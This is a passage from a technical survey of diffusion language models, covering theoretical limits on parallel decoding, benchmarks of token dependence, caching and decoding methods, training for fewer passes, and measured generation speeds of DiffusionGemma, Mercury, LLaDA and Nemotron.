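Jiang and colleagues also found a task that a model can do in two passes with revision, but not in any fixed number of passes without it. The task is to write a random string of bits with an even number of 1s. On the first pass, the model writes random bits and ends the string with a 0. On the second, it keeps the first bit and changes every other bit to 1 if it differed from the bit to its left in the draft, or to 0 if it matched. The draft 0110 becomes 0101. Each 1 in the result marks a change of value in the draft, counting from a 0 placed before the first bit. Because the draft also ends in 0, the number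 of changes is always even. A model that can't revise eventually has to choose its last bits to suit all the others. The proof shows that networks of fixed depth, in a class that includes transformers with limited numerical precision, can't do this for long strings.

The same trick would work for the ten city pairs. The model could draw all twenty words at once, then change the second word of each pair to match the first. The first word has to stay fixed, because if both words changed to match each other, "New Angeles" would become "Los York".

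These proofs show that suitable networks exist, but not that training finds them. Jiang and colleagues also warn that fewer passes do not necessarily reduce computation or time. A diffusion model does more arithmetic in each pass than an AR model, and may be slower if the chip lacks the spare capacity to do it in parallel.

### Testing tasks with strong dependence

Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench to see whether the theoretical limits show up in real models. It has 17 tasks: ten operations on a queue of customers, five writing tasks and two puzzles. Most are easy for a person. In the main tests, LLaDA 1.5 handled queues of three to six names while the researchers varied the number of tokens it wrote per pass.

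Accuracy at copying the queue stayed almost perfect at any speed. Accuracy at replacing a randomly chosen customer was almost perfect at one token per pass but fell quickly as the number of tokens per pass rose. When asked to replace the customer at a stated place in the queue, LLaDA 1.5 got fewer than half right even at one token per pass, but its accuracy didn't fall further when it wrote faster. Accuracy at shuffling fell from near-perfect to zero, more steeply than in any of the other queue tasks. In the writing tasks, grammar suffered least in paraphrases, where the source text constrains the wording, and most when the model had to make a sentence out of unrelated words.

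The results also show why a sum of entropies is safer than a separate test for each token. A common rule accepts every token whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. If the task is to replace one of 20 customers at random, each customer is 95% likely to stay, so every position passes and nobody is replaced. If each name is one token, the entropy at each position is about 0.2, and DiffusionGemma's entropy budget would accept only one position in the first pass.

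Further training didn't remove the problem. After Kang and colleagues trained LLaDA 1.5 on the queue tasks, it could replace the customer at a specified position almost perfectly, even when generating many tokens per pass. Random replacement and shuffling still got worse as the number of tokens per pass rose, as the theory predicts. Asking the model to reason first helped, but took eight times as many tokens. Remasking methods that need no retraining brought no improvement, so the theoretical benefit of revision doesn't automatically carry over to a network that hasn't learned to revise.

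Mercury, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, showed the same weakness with queues of 5 to 20 names. It reversed them almost perfectly but failed increasingly often at shuffling them, although any order counts as a correct shuffle. The AR models in the comparison did better at shuffling than at reversing. These tests date from October 2025, before DiffusionGemma existed, and the researchers chose the tasks to expose dependence. The researchers also found that standard mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks cover only a narrow range of difficulty for parallel writing, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well a model does on tasks like shuffling.

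### The order in which tokens settle

Dependence between tokens also affects which parts of a block the model settles first. A token is easier to predict when the words it depends on are already there, and in most text those words are to its left. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) observe that fast diffusion models often end up decoding from left to right. They attribute this partly to training data with long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. A model they trained on several independent lines of reasoning for each problem did better at mathematics under parallel decoding than models trained on the usual long chains, and its advantage grew with the number of tokens per pass.

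Asaria and colleagues measured the order in which tokens settle in DiffusionGemma. They recorded which positions the software accepted at each step in 600 generations (20 prompts for each of six kinds of task, with five random seeds per prompt). They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if tokens settle strictly from left to right, 0 if position makes no difference and −1 if they settle strictly from right to left. Tokens accepted in the same step count as ties.

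| Task | Kendall's tau | Tokens accepted per step | Pairs of tokens accepted in the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| Structured data (JSON) | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

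DiffusionGemma leans towards left-to-right order without following it strictly. The tendency is stronger over longer distances. On GSM8K, tau rose from 0.59 for groups of 4 tokens to 0.91 for groups of 64. JSON is the exception, perhaps because its brackets and field names are predictable wherever they appear. In 380 of the 600 generations, the software dropped at least one token it had accepted earlier, and it dropped an average of 7.5 per generation.

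Asaria and colleagues describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model, but Google DeepMind trained it with uniform noise. They also treat the entropy of accepted tokens, 0.002 to 0.012, as well below the limit of 0.1. That limit applies to the sum over all the tokens accepted in a step, so 25 tokens at 0.004 each would reach it.

Working from left to right may be an advantage. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) separates two possible causes of error, accepting several tokens per step and accepting them out of order. On GSM8K, rules that accepted tokens only at the frontier, the left edge of the unfinished text, beat rules that accepted confident tokens anywhere by 3 to 46 percentage points, depending on the model. Accepting several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points, except on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, where it lowered accuracy by a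 few points.

On ordinary reasoning tasks, then, the greater danger is that a token settles before the text it depends on. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) tests a similar remedy, in which the network still predicts the whole canvas but the software can accept only tokens near the leftmost unresolved position. DiffusionGemma may suffer less from early acceptance because it can revise its tokens.

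Left-to-right order doesn't suit every task. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that masked models solving Sudoku tend to fill in the easier blanks first, wherever they are in the grid. A correct entry depends on numbers in every direction, so a strict left-to-right order would force the model to guess at a hard cell before filling in the easy ones that would determine it.

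## How have the passes been made fewer and cheaper?

In 2025, open diffusion models were slower than autoregressive models of the same size, even though they could in principle generate many tokens per pass. Llama 3 8B generated text 13.7 times as fast as LLaDA 8B on a set of benchmarks, a result that Peng and colleagues call a paradox.

LLaDA was slower than an AR model because it gave its best answers when it wrote about one token per pass, so it needed as many passes. Each pass also covered the whole text, because LLaDA had no KV cache. With a 920-token prompt and a 256-token reply, LLaDA computes 1,176 positions in each of 256 passes, or about 301,000 in total. An AR model with a cache computes about 1,175. The difference in speed was far smaller than this 256-fold difference in arithmetic, because the AR model left most of the chip idle.

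Gwak, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Masked Diffusion Large Language Models*, break the time for a reply into parts:

latency ≈ Σ (passes in the step × time per pass + time to choose tokens) + system overhead

where the sum runs over the denoising steps. Caching shortens each pass, while better decoding rules and further training reduce the number of steps. The formula also shows why a count of steps is a poor guide to speed on its own, since a method may need several passes per step or spend a long time choosing tokens.

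Speed-up figures also depend on the baseline. Given the gap Peng and colleagues cite, a method had to make LLaDA almost 14 times faster to match Llama 3's speed.

### Reusing work between passes

Block diffusion allows an exact cache, but the model has to learn block-wise attention first. Fast-dLLM caches without any retraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM*, applied it to LLaDA and Dream, whose attention runs in both directions over the whole text. The software divides the reply into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and handles each one as follows:

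1. It computes the keys and values of the prompt and any finished blocks, and stores them.
2. It reuses them in every denoising step of the current block, recomputing only that block and the blanks after it.
3. When the block is complete, it recomputes the keys and values of the whole text and moves on.

The cache is approximate because the prompt's keys and values should change whenever the model fills a blank. Wu and colleagues measured the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1 between neighbouring steps but fell as the steps were further apart, especially in the later layers. Reuse within one block is therefore fairly safe, and refreshing the cache after each block keeps the errors from building up.

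A variant called DualCache also stores the keys and values of the blanks after the current block. For a 256-token prompt and a 256-token reply, a full pass takes 7.68 trillion operations. Caching the prompt halves that, and DualCache cuts it to 0.48 trillion because the model computes only 32 of the 512 positions. Peak memory rises slightly, from 15.07 to 15.36 gigabytes.

On GSM8K, with five worked examples in the prompt, the prompt cache alone raised LLaDA's speed on an A100 from 6.7 to 21.2 tokens per second without lowering its accuracy. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy usually falls by one or two percentage points, but some of their results show larger drops. In a test with eight worked examples and space for 512 output tokens, adding the prompt cache lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 74.8%.

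Other methods decide token by token what to reuse. dKV-Cache stores a position's keys and values one denoising step after the model fills that position. dLLM-Cache compares each token's internal features between steps and recomputes those that have changed most. When Wu and colleagues tested dLLM-Cache on GSM8K, it generated 18.0 tokens per second, against 21.2 for their own prompt cache, at almost the same accuracy.

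DPad saves work by ignoring most of the distant blanks. With space for 512 tokens, DPad combined with Fast-dLLM's prompt cache and decoding rule generated 53.8 tokens per second, compared with 35.3 for Fast-dLLM alone. Its accuracy was also about two points higher. Much of the computation left after prompt caching was therefore for blanks that contributed little to the answer.

### Accepting every confident token

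Fast-dLLM reduces the number of passes by accepting every token whose confidence meets a threshold, usually 90%, where DiffusionGemma uses an entropy budget. If no token in the block meets the threshold, it accepts the most confident one, so each pass accepts at least one token.

Wu and colleagues proved when this is safe. Suppose the model gives its first choice a probability above 1 − ε at each of n positions. Choosing the most likely token at every position separately then gives the most likely combination, provided that

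(n + 1) × ε ≤ 1

With a threshold of 90%, ε is 0.1, so the guarantee covers up to nine tokens per pass. It applies only when the software always takes the most likely token. It also assumes that the model's single-token predictions all come from one consistent distribution over whole texts, which is only roughly true. The previous section's queue of 20 customers, each 95% likely to stay, falls just outside the guarantee.

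On GSM8K, LLaDA wrote 3.25 tokens per pass with the 90% threshold and 7.01 with a 50% threshold. A variant of the rule applies the inequality directly, accepting more tokens when the model's confidence in them is higher. It was about 40% faster than the fixed threshold but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1 to 2.4 points.

Caching and the threshold together raised LLaDA's speed on GSM8K from 6.7 to 54.4 tokens per second, an 8.1-fold gain, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.5%. Fast-dLLM's best-known figure, a 27.6-fold gain, comes from a test with eight worked examples in the prompt and space for 1,024 output tokens. In that test LLaDA ran at 0.7 tokens per second and Fast-dLLM at 19.3, and accuracy fell from 77.3% to 76.0%. With the same prompts and space for only 256 tokens, Fast-dLLM ran at 46.3 tokens per second and LLaDA at 4.9, a 9.4-fold gain. The largest gain came from the slowest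 setting because extra space slows the baseline most. LLaDA recomputes all of that space at every pass, and the reported speeds count only the tokens before the end of the answer. Dream's largest gain was 7.8-fold.

Peng and colleagues independently tested Fast-dLLM's methods against Llama 3.1 8B, running one request at a time on an A800, a variant of the A100. LLaDA with the threshold overtook Llama at moderate output lengths when prompts were short, but stayed slightly behind when they were long.

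The threshold did better on Fast-dLLM v2, a 7-billion-parameter AR model that its developers converted to block diffusion, which gives it an exact cache. The model's speed rose to as much as 3.1 times its previous level, from 46 to 142 tokens per second, and it was faster than Llama 3.1 8B, an AR model, at every length tested. However, the tests used a standard software library rather than a tuned serving engine, and the lead disappeared when a batch held more than two to four requests.

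### Training the model to take longer strides

Simply cutting the number of passes lowers accuracy sharply, because the model has to choose tokens before it has enough context to predict them. Several groups have therefore trained models to produce in a few passes the text that would otherwise take many.

Image models normally remove noise in many small steps. Consistency training, which comes from image generation, teaches a model to jump from any point along the way directly to the finished image. Consistency diffusion language models (*CDLM*) adapt this training to text. According to *CDLM* (2025), the text version follows the sequence of partly filled texts that a diffusion model passes through, instead of the smooth path that an image follows.

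Together AI's *Consistency diffusion language models* (2026), an account by the method's developers, describes the training. A diffusion model acts as the teacher and writes replies of up to 256 tokens in blocks of 32, filling one blank per pass. The software records every intermediate text and some of the teacher's internal results. A student model then learns from these records with a block-wise attention pattern, which allows an exact cache. Its training loss has three parts:

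- **Distillation.** The student sees a partly filled block and learns to match the teacher's predictions for the blanks that the teacher went on to fill. This teaches it to fill several blanks at once.
- **Consistency.** For positions that remain blank, the student's predictions should agree with those it makes later, when more of the block is in place.
- **Ordinary denoising.** The student also practises restoring masked text, which helps it keep its general ability, particularly in mathematics.

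The trained version of Dream needed 4.1 to 7.7 times fewer steps than the original, with only minor changes in accuracy on most tasks. Latency fell by up to 11.2 times on GSM8K and 14.5 times on MBPP. Steps fell by at most 7.7 times, so each pass on MBPP must also have become at least 1.9 times faster. The trained version's answers were also sometimes shorter, which reduces latency without generating tokens any faster. All of these gains are over Dream, so they don't show how the method compares with an autoregressive model.

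To test whether the training mattered, Together AI also ran the original model with the same small number of steps. The original model's accuracy fell markedly, while the trained model kept its quality at about half the latency. *Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a separate method with the same initials, which trains the model to make predictions that don't depend on the order in which earlier tokens were settled.

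dParallel trains a masked model to become certain of its blanks sooner, so that more of them pass the threshold at once. Wu and colleagues report that it reduced LLaDA's steps on GSM8K from 256 to about 30. In their tests it ran at 49.9 tokens per second, and adding Fast-dLLM's prompt cache raised this to 92.0. Accuracy was 77.1% with the cache and 76.5% without it, compared with 79.3% for the original LLaDA. Having fewer steps in each block also makes the approximate cache more accurate, because the stored keys and values have less time to go out of date.

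### Teaching a masked model to correct itself

The more tokens the software accepts per pass, the more often a masked model builds on an early mistake that it can't undo. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DMax*, measured the effect on LLaDA-2.0-mini, a small model in the LLaDA family, by lowering the acceptance threshold on GSM8K. They then repeated the test after applying their own method:

| Threshold | Original: tokens per pass | Original: accuracy | DMax: tokens per pass | DMax: accuracy |
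|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.04 | 92.6% | 3.00 | 93.3% |
| 0.50 | 4.47 | 78.0% | 5.48 | 92.1% |
| 0 | 7.86 | 0.9% | 6.01 | 90.4% |

At a threshold of 0, the software accepts a guess at every position in the first pass. The original model can't repair those guesses, so almost every answer is wrong. DMax revises them in later passes and loses only about two points of accuracy.

The training exposes the model to its own mistakes. The software hides 75% of the tokens in a text, has the model fill them all at once, and then asks it to recover the original from both versions:

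loss = −Σ log p(original token | text with blanks) − Σ log p(original token | text filled in by the model)

Both sums run over every position. Ordinary uniform noise would also teach the model to replace wrong tokens, but its errors are random words that the model would rarely write. When Chen and colleagues used uniform noise, accuracy fell to 68.7% on GSM8K and from 84.2% to 15.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. DiffusionGemma shows that uniform noise can work, so the drop probably reflects how hard it is to convert a masked model with a short run of extra training.

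DMax also changes what the model receives as input during generation. For each accepted position, the software mixes the vector for the predicted token with the vector for a blank:

input = c × (vector of the predicted token) + (1 − c) × (vector of the blank)

where c is the model's confidence in the token. It then rescales the result to a normal length. A token with 95% confidence looks almost like a settled word, and one with 40% confidence looks more like a blank, so the model can tell which of its earlier choices to doubt. Without this mixing, accuracy at a threshold of 0 was 68.2%. Mixing depends on the special training: when the researchers applied the new decoding method to the original model, it scored 0%.

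Chen and colleagues trained one model for mathematics and another for programming, using 0.7 million and 1.0 million answers that LLaDA-2.0-mini itself had written. With a threshold of 0.5, the mathematics model went from 2.04 to 5.48 tokens per pass on GSM8K, while accuracy fell from 92.6% to 92.1%. On MATH-500 it went from 2.58 to 5.94 tokens per pass, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The programming model, with a threshold of 0.65, more than doubled its tokens per pass on MBPP and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. Each model was trained for one subject, so the results don't show whether one general model could learn to correct itself equally well on every kind of text.

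### Starting the next block early

In block diffusion, the model can't start a block until the previous one is finished, even when only a few difficult tokens are still undecided. Discrete diffusion forcing (D2F) removes this wait by training the model to predict a block from earlier blocks that are still partly blank (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion LLMs Can Do Faster-than-AR Inference via Discrete Diffusion Forcing*).

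Once the first block has settled, say, three-quarters of its tokens, the software can start the second block, and perhaps the third soon after, so a single pass works on several blocks at different stages. As the earlier blocks fill in, the later ones get better context. Starting later blocks sooner does more work in parallel but gives them less reliable context, and a setting controls this balance between speed and quality. The model learns the method by distillation from an existing diffusion model, and it still uses a KV cache.

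On GSM8K, the resulting D2F models ran more than 2.5 times as fast as the AR models Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They could be more than 50 times as fast as the original LLaDA and Dream, at comparable quality. If both figures describe similar conditions, the AR models were around 20 times as fast as the original diffusion models, so most of the 50-fold gain closed that gap. D2F still gave open diffusion models one of their first clear speed leads over AR models of similar size.

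### Reward and distillation in one stage

After the first stage of its training, DiffusionGemma wrote good text with many denoising steps, although it was somewhat weaker than the original Gemma 4 at advanced reasoning and programming. Its text quality collapsed when it took only a few steps.

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers and, separately, distillation to reduce the steps. Reinforcement learning scores the answers and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Google DeepMind combined the two methods in the second stage, called sampler distillation and reinforcement learning (SD-RL). The model acts as its own teacher, answering mathematics, programming and other prompts with a high limit on steps and only mild sharpening of its probabilities, which gives its best quality. Each update to the weights then makes high-scoring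 answers more likely and trains the model to produce text of that quality in fewer steps.

The rule that ends a block early automatically adjusts the difficulty of this training. At first the model is uncertain, so few blocks pass the stopping test and the teacher takes many steps. Training lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, so blocks finish sooner and the model learns from shorter and shorter sequences of steps. The model keeps getting faster as entropy falls, even after its answers stop improving, so there is more reason to continue training past that point than in reinforcement learning for AR models.

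SD-RL raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, which cut the passes for a 256-token block from about 50 to about 13. The model's average score on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming problems) also rose by 10 points. These gains are relative to an earlier version of DiffusionGemma, and Gemma 4 still scores higher on both benchmarks. Because the same updates improved quality and speed, the result doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from that of distillation. The final model's answers are also about half as long, which further reduces the total number of passes.

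A low step count can be misleading. With a limit of 48 steps, the earlier version often began reasoning soundly on GPQA-Diamond but then fell into the repetitive loops described above. These loops made its blocks end early, so it appeared to need few steps even though its accuracy was poor.

In tests without early stopping or sharpened probabilities, the model kept improving before SD-RL up to 192 steps per block, which is close to writing one token at a time in any order. After SD-RL, it improved quickly up to 48 steps and gained little after that, so an operator can't recover much quality by running the released model for longer.

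### How much faster could the passes get?

In *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion*, NVIDIA researchers Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2026) estimated how many tokens per pass a diffusion model could write if the software always accepted the right predictions and no others. They call this a speed-of-light analysis because it sets an upper limit for a given model.

The 8-billion-parameter masked model first wrote each block by accepting only its most confident token in each pass. The finished block became the target. The software then started again from blanks and, after each pass, compared the model's predictions with the target. Accepting every match at once could make later predictions differ from the target, so the software searched for the largest group of matches that still led to exactly the same text, using up to 5,000 simulated passes per block.

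On 713 prompts from SPEED-Bench, a test set for generation speed, the model could settle at most 7.60 tokens per pass on average with blocks of 32. An ordinary confidence threshold gave about 3. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because the 3 comes from different benchmarks and the 7.60 leaves out the extra pass that updates the cache after each block. Including that pass lowers the limit to 6.02. Fu and colleagues found this 76.5% higher than the 3.41 the same model reaches when it drafts tokens by diffusion and checks them in AR mode.

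The limit ranges from 3.49 tokens per pass for role-play to 11.26 for multilingual prompts, perhaps because open-ended writing leaves more choices undecided. It also depends on block size. With blocks of 8, the limit was only 4.17 tokens per pass, but the model averaged 65.4% accuracy on ten benchmarks, compared with 61.8% with blocks of 32.

This method needs the finished text in advance, so no real sampler can use it. Fu and colleagues tried to approximate it by training a small extra network to predict whether each guess would match the slow method's eventual choice of token. This raised tokens per pass by a factor of about 1.3 at the same accuracy, only part of the gain possible with the finished text.

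The limit applies to one trained model that never revises an accepted token, and it assumes the model must reproduce the text it writes when decoding slowly, whether or not the answer is correct. Further training can therefore change the limit. DiffusionGemma averages nearly 20 tokens per pass, well above the 7.60 that NVIDIA calculated for its own model, although DiffusionGemma was measured on different tasks and uses blocks eight times as long.

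## How much faster is a single request?

Writing 20 tokens per pass doesn't make a model 20 times as fast, because a diffusion pass takes longer than an AR pass. For a request that has the chip to itself, the gain is

speed-up over AR decoding = TPF ÷ r

where TPF is the number of tokens per forward pass and r is the time for one diffusion pass divided by the time for one AR pass. If r is 3, a diffusion model has to write more than three tokens per pass to be faster at all.

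### The sum for DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind timed DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4 26B, the AR model it came from. Both ran on one H100 in 8-bit precision (FP8), with a batch size of 1, a 4,096-token prompt and 1,024 output tokens. A diffusion pass took 13.56 milliseconds on average. Gemma 4 generated 204 tokens per second, or one every 4.9 milliseconds, so r is about 2.8.

Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, DiffusionGemma averaged 19.74 tokens per pass. Its speed is therefore

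19.74 tokens ÷ 0.01356 seconds = 1,456 tokens per second

which is 7.1 times the AR model's speed. Gemma 4 can also run with multi-token prediction (MTP), a form of speculative decoding, and then reaches 303 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma is 4.8 times as fast as that. The figure of 1,456 comes from a calculation, but the speeds that Google DeepMind recorded on the seven benchmarks average almost the same, 1,479.

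By the same formula, at 13.56 milliseconds per pass, DiffusionGemma needs 2.8 tokens per pass to match plain Gemma 4 and 4.1 to match Gemma 4 with MTP. Before the second stage of its training, it generated about 5 tokens per pass, which would have given about 370 tokens per second, only a little faster than MTP. Most of its lead therefore comes from that second stage, which cut the number of denoising steps.

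### Why 256 positions cost so little more than one

A DiffusionGemma pass computes 256 positions where Gemma 4 computes one, but it takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time (12.63 milliseconds against about 4). An AR pass spends most of its time loading weights and launching operations, and a diffusion pass does much of that work only once for all 256 positions. Both models also spend about a millisecond per pass on work outside the GPU, such as converting token numbers back into text, which lowers r from 3.2 for the GPU alone to 2.8 for the whole pass.

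Most of the extra GPU time goes to loading experts, sampling and attention. Each layer of Gemma 4 has 128 small subnetworks, called experts, and uses 8 of them for each token. An AR pass for one request loads only those 8. In a test on the text of old books, the 256 tokens of a canvas together used about 84 experts per layer, and loading these made the expert layers 4.3 times slower. If experts were chosen at random, the canvas would need practically all 128, so tokens in the same passage evidently share many of their experts.

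As a rough estimate from the parameter counts, each expert accounts for about 0.18 billion weights over all the layers, so a diffusion pass loads some 17 billion weights, compared with 3.8 billion for an AR pass. At one byte per weight, loading the 17 billion weights takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds, or two-fifths of the pass, so DiffusionGemma is still partly memory-bound. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so its diffusion passes would load no more weights than its AR passes. Google DeepMind puts the slowdown of the equivalent dense layers at less than a factor of two. However, a dense model as large as DiffusionGemma would have to load all 25 gigabytes in every pass of either kind, which would give it a lower r but also a slower AR baseline.

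Sampling, which turns the network's output into tokens, takes 3.06 milliseconds in DiffusionGemma and 0.56 in Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma has to calculate about 67 million probabilities, one for each of 262,000 vocabulary entries at each of 256 positions. It then averages the token vectors for self-conditioning, which carries the model's previous prediction into the next step. The developers used standard PyTorch operations to make the code easier for others to extend, and hand-written GPU routines might run faster. Even if sampling were as fast as in Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma would write about 1,780 tokens per second, roughly a fifth more than now.

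Attention takes four times as long as in Gemma 4. AR models can use a fast routine designed for a single new token, but that routine doesn't work for 256 positions that all attend to one another, so DiffusionGemma uses FlashAttention-4, a highly tuned general routine. Everything else in the pass takes at most twice as long.

### A lower figure from vLLM

vLLM's developers, working with Google DeepMind, measured DiffusionGemma at 1,008 tokens per second on an H100, again with FP8 and one request. That is 31% below 1,456. Either the model wrote fewer tokens per pass in their test or each pass took longer. With passes of 13.56 milliseconds, 1,008 tokens per second works out at 13.7 tokens per pass. With 19.74 tokens per pass, it works out at 19.6 milliseconds.

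The developers published neither quantity, and both explanations are plausible. DiffusionGemma's tokens per pass vary from 9 to 24 with the task, so a different choice of prompts could account for the whole gap. The software may also have improved between Google's launch announcement in June 2026 and Google DeepMind's later technical report. The announcement gave a figure similar to vLLM's, more than 1,000 tokens per second on an H100, and more than 700 on the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

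DiffusionGemma's speedup depends as much on the baseline as on its own speed. According to vLLM's developers, the model was about 5 times as fast as plain AR decoding on the H100, which implies a baseline of about 200 tokens per second, close to Google DeepMind's 204. They found it only 2.6 times as fast as AR decoding with MTP, which implies a baseline of about 390 tokens per second, well above Google DeepMind's 303. Google DeepMind also used different text for the two sides of its MTP comparison, measuring DiffusionGemma on its seven benchmarks and Gemma 4 on SPEED-Bench. A speedup of 7 times over plain AR decoding has fairly good support if the prompts suit the model, but the speedup over AR decoding with MTP could be anywhere from 2.6 to 4.8 times.

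On an H200, vLLM's developers measured 1,288 tokens per second, 28% more than on the H100. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but about 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, so this gain fits the estimate that loading weights still takes a large part of each pass. Their figures imply that the AR baseline rose much less, to about 215 tokens per second. This is consistent with Chen's finding that both launch overhead and bandwidth limit AR models on fast chips, although the published ratios are too coarse to be conclusive.

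Google DeepMind also cites a test in which Unsloth, which makes software for running and fine-tuning models, reached up to 2,000 tokens per second on an RTX 6000.

### Other diffusion models

Google DeepMind ran two other open-weight diffusion models, one request at a time. LLaDA 2.1 Flash, with 100 billion parameters, generated 375 tokens per second on eight B200s, GPUs from the generation after the H100. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 14B generated 49 tokens per second on one H100. Both used 16-bit numbers. Google DeepMind estimates that using 8-bit numbers (FP8) typically makes a model about 1.5 times as fast and at most twice as fast, so precision explains only a small part of DiffusionGemma's lead.

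LLaDA 2.1 Flash wrote 4.63 tokens per pass, so by the formula each pass took about 12 milliseconds. That is slightly less than DiffusionGemma's time, but LLaDA 2.1 Flash ran on eight newer chips. Nemotron wrote only 1.79 tokens per pass, and each pass took about 37 milliseconds. DiffusionGemma was 30 times as fast as Nemotron because it wrote 11 times as many tokens per pass and its passes were 2.7 times as fast.

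The figure of 49 is a poor guide to how fast Nemotron can run. Fu and colleagues, who built it, report 2.74 tokens per pass for the 14B model in its diffusion mode, on a different set of benchmarks. For single requests, they recommend another mode, self-speculation, in which the model drafts tokens by diffusion and checks them as an AR model. In this mode, their 8B model reached 1,015 tokens per second on a GB200, a chip from the same generation as the B200. That was almost four times the model's AR speed. On an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, it reached 277 tokens per second with FP8 and 525 with 4-bit numbers. On a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, the figures were 77.5 and 112.5.

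Those tests favoured the model somewhat. They covered four of SPEED-Bench's eleven categories (mathematics, programming, reasoning and multilingual text), which Fu and colleagues describe as friendly to diffusion. On average, the AR check accepted 8.69 drafted tokens at a time in these four categories, compared with 6.82 across all eleven.

The Mercury models are harder to compare because customers can only reach them over the internet. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2* reports 1,009 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports 1,107 for the next version. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports 1,068 for the newest, Mercury 3, and describes it as more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and 4 to 8 times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. That implies about 130 to 270 tokens per second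 for those two AR models.

Google DeepMind estimated Mercury 2's speed from outside. It sent benchmark questions through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and recorded how long each reply took. It then fitted the times to

total time = α × (prompt tokens processed) + β × (output tokens) + γ

where α is the time to process one prompt token, β is the time to write one output token and γ covers fixed delays such as the network. The speed is 1/β. Averaged over the same seven benchmarks, it came to 600 tokens per second with Mercury 2 set to high reasoning effort and 547 at medium effort. Some replies got stuck in a loop and ran very quickly to the 50,000-token limit, which pushed the estimates up. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench-v6 alone, the average was 489.

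Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found a median of about 987 tokens per second for Mercury 2, with substantial variation. That is close to Inception's own figure but much higher than Google DeepMind's estimate. Google DeepMind suggests that different hardware, serving software or test questions could explain the gap. It used its lower estimate to claim that DiffusionGemma is about 2.5 times as fast as Mercury 2. With either of the other two figures, DiffusionGemma would be about 1.5 times as fast.

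| Model | Tokens per second | Hardware and precision | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 1,456 | One H100, 8-bit | Google DeepMind |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 1,008 | One H100, 8-bit | vLLM |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 1,288 | One H200, 8-bit | vLLM |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | 375 | Eight B200s, 16-bit | Google DeepMind |
| Nemotron 14B, diffusion mode | 49 | One H100, 16-bit | Google DeepMind |
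| Nemotron 8B, self-speculation | 1,015 | GB200 | Fu and colleagues |
| Mercury 2 | 600 | Public service | Google DeepMind |
| Mercury 2 | 987 | Undisclosed | Artificial Analysis |
| Mercury 2 | 1,009 | Blackwell GPUs | Inception |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,107 | Not specified | Inception |
| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | NVIDIA GPUs | Inception |

These figures aren't comparable enough to rank the models. A speed reported for "NVIDIA GPUs" doesn't specify how many GPUs were used for each request, and a public service may be handling other customers' requests at the same time. Google DeepMind lists Gemini Diffusion, Seed Diffusion and the first Mercury among earlier diffusion models but left all three out of its speed tests.

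Independent comparisons under the same conditions are rare. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, ran a range of open diffusion models on the same benchmarks because earlier studies had used different tasks, output lengths and numbers of steps. They measured memory use and the amount of arithmetic, but not tokens per second.

### The wait for the first text

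These speeds leave out prefill, where diffusion saves no time because DiffusionGemma handles it as an AR model does. If prefill takes half a second and the reply is 256 tokens long, Gemma 4 would finish after about 1.75 seconds and DiffusionGemma after about 0.68. The whole request would then be 2.6 times as fast with DiffusionGemma, rather than 7 times.

After prefill, an AR model can show its first token almost immediately. In vLLM, DiffusionGemma shows nothing until it commits a block, and then all 256 tokens appear at once. An average block needs 12 denoising steps and a commit pass, which take about 0.18 seconds. Gemma 4 would have generated 36 tokens by then, but it would need about another second to reach 256. A block that uses all 48 steps would take about 0.66 seconds to appear.

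A delay of a fifth of a second before text appears hardly matters to someone reading on a screen. It matters more when the reply is only a few words long, because the model computes all 256 positions even for a short answer. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, the model had to write 20 binary digits, each depending on the two before it. The answer was 40 tokens long, including the spaces between digits, and took 7 steps. At the pass times given above, that is about 95 milliseconds, compared with 196 for an AR model, so the gain is only twofold. When the digits depended on a string in the prompt instead of on one another, the model needed 4 steps, and the gain would be 3.6-fold.

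Inception's *When Every Millisecond Matters* gives a time to first token of under 300 milliseconds for the Mercury models.

### The wait for a complete answer

DiffusionGemma's speed varies about twofold between tasks, but the time per answer varies much more. The table gives Google DeepMind's averages for one request at a time on an H100, without prefill. The model reasoned before answering, except in the last column.

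| Task | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer | Seconds without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.2 | 1,866 | 883 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
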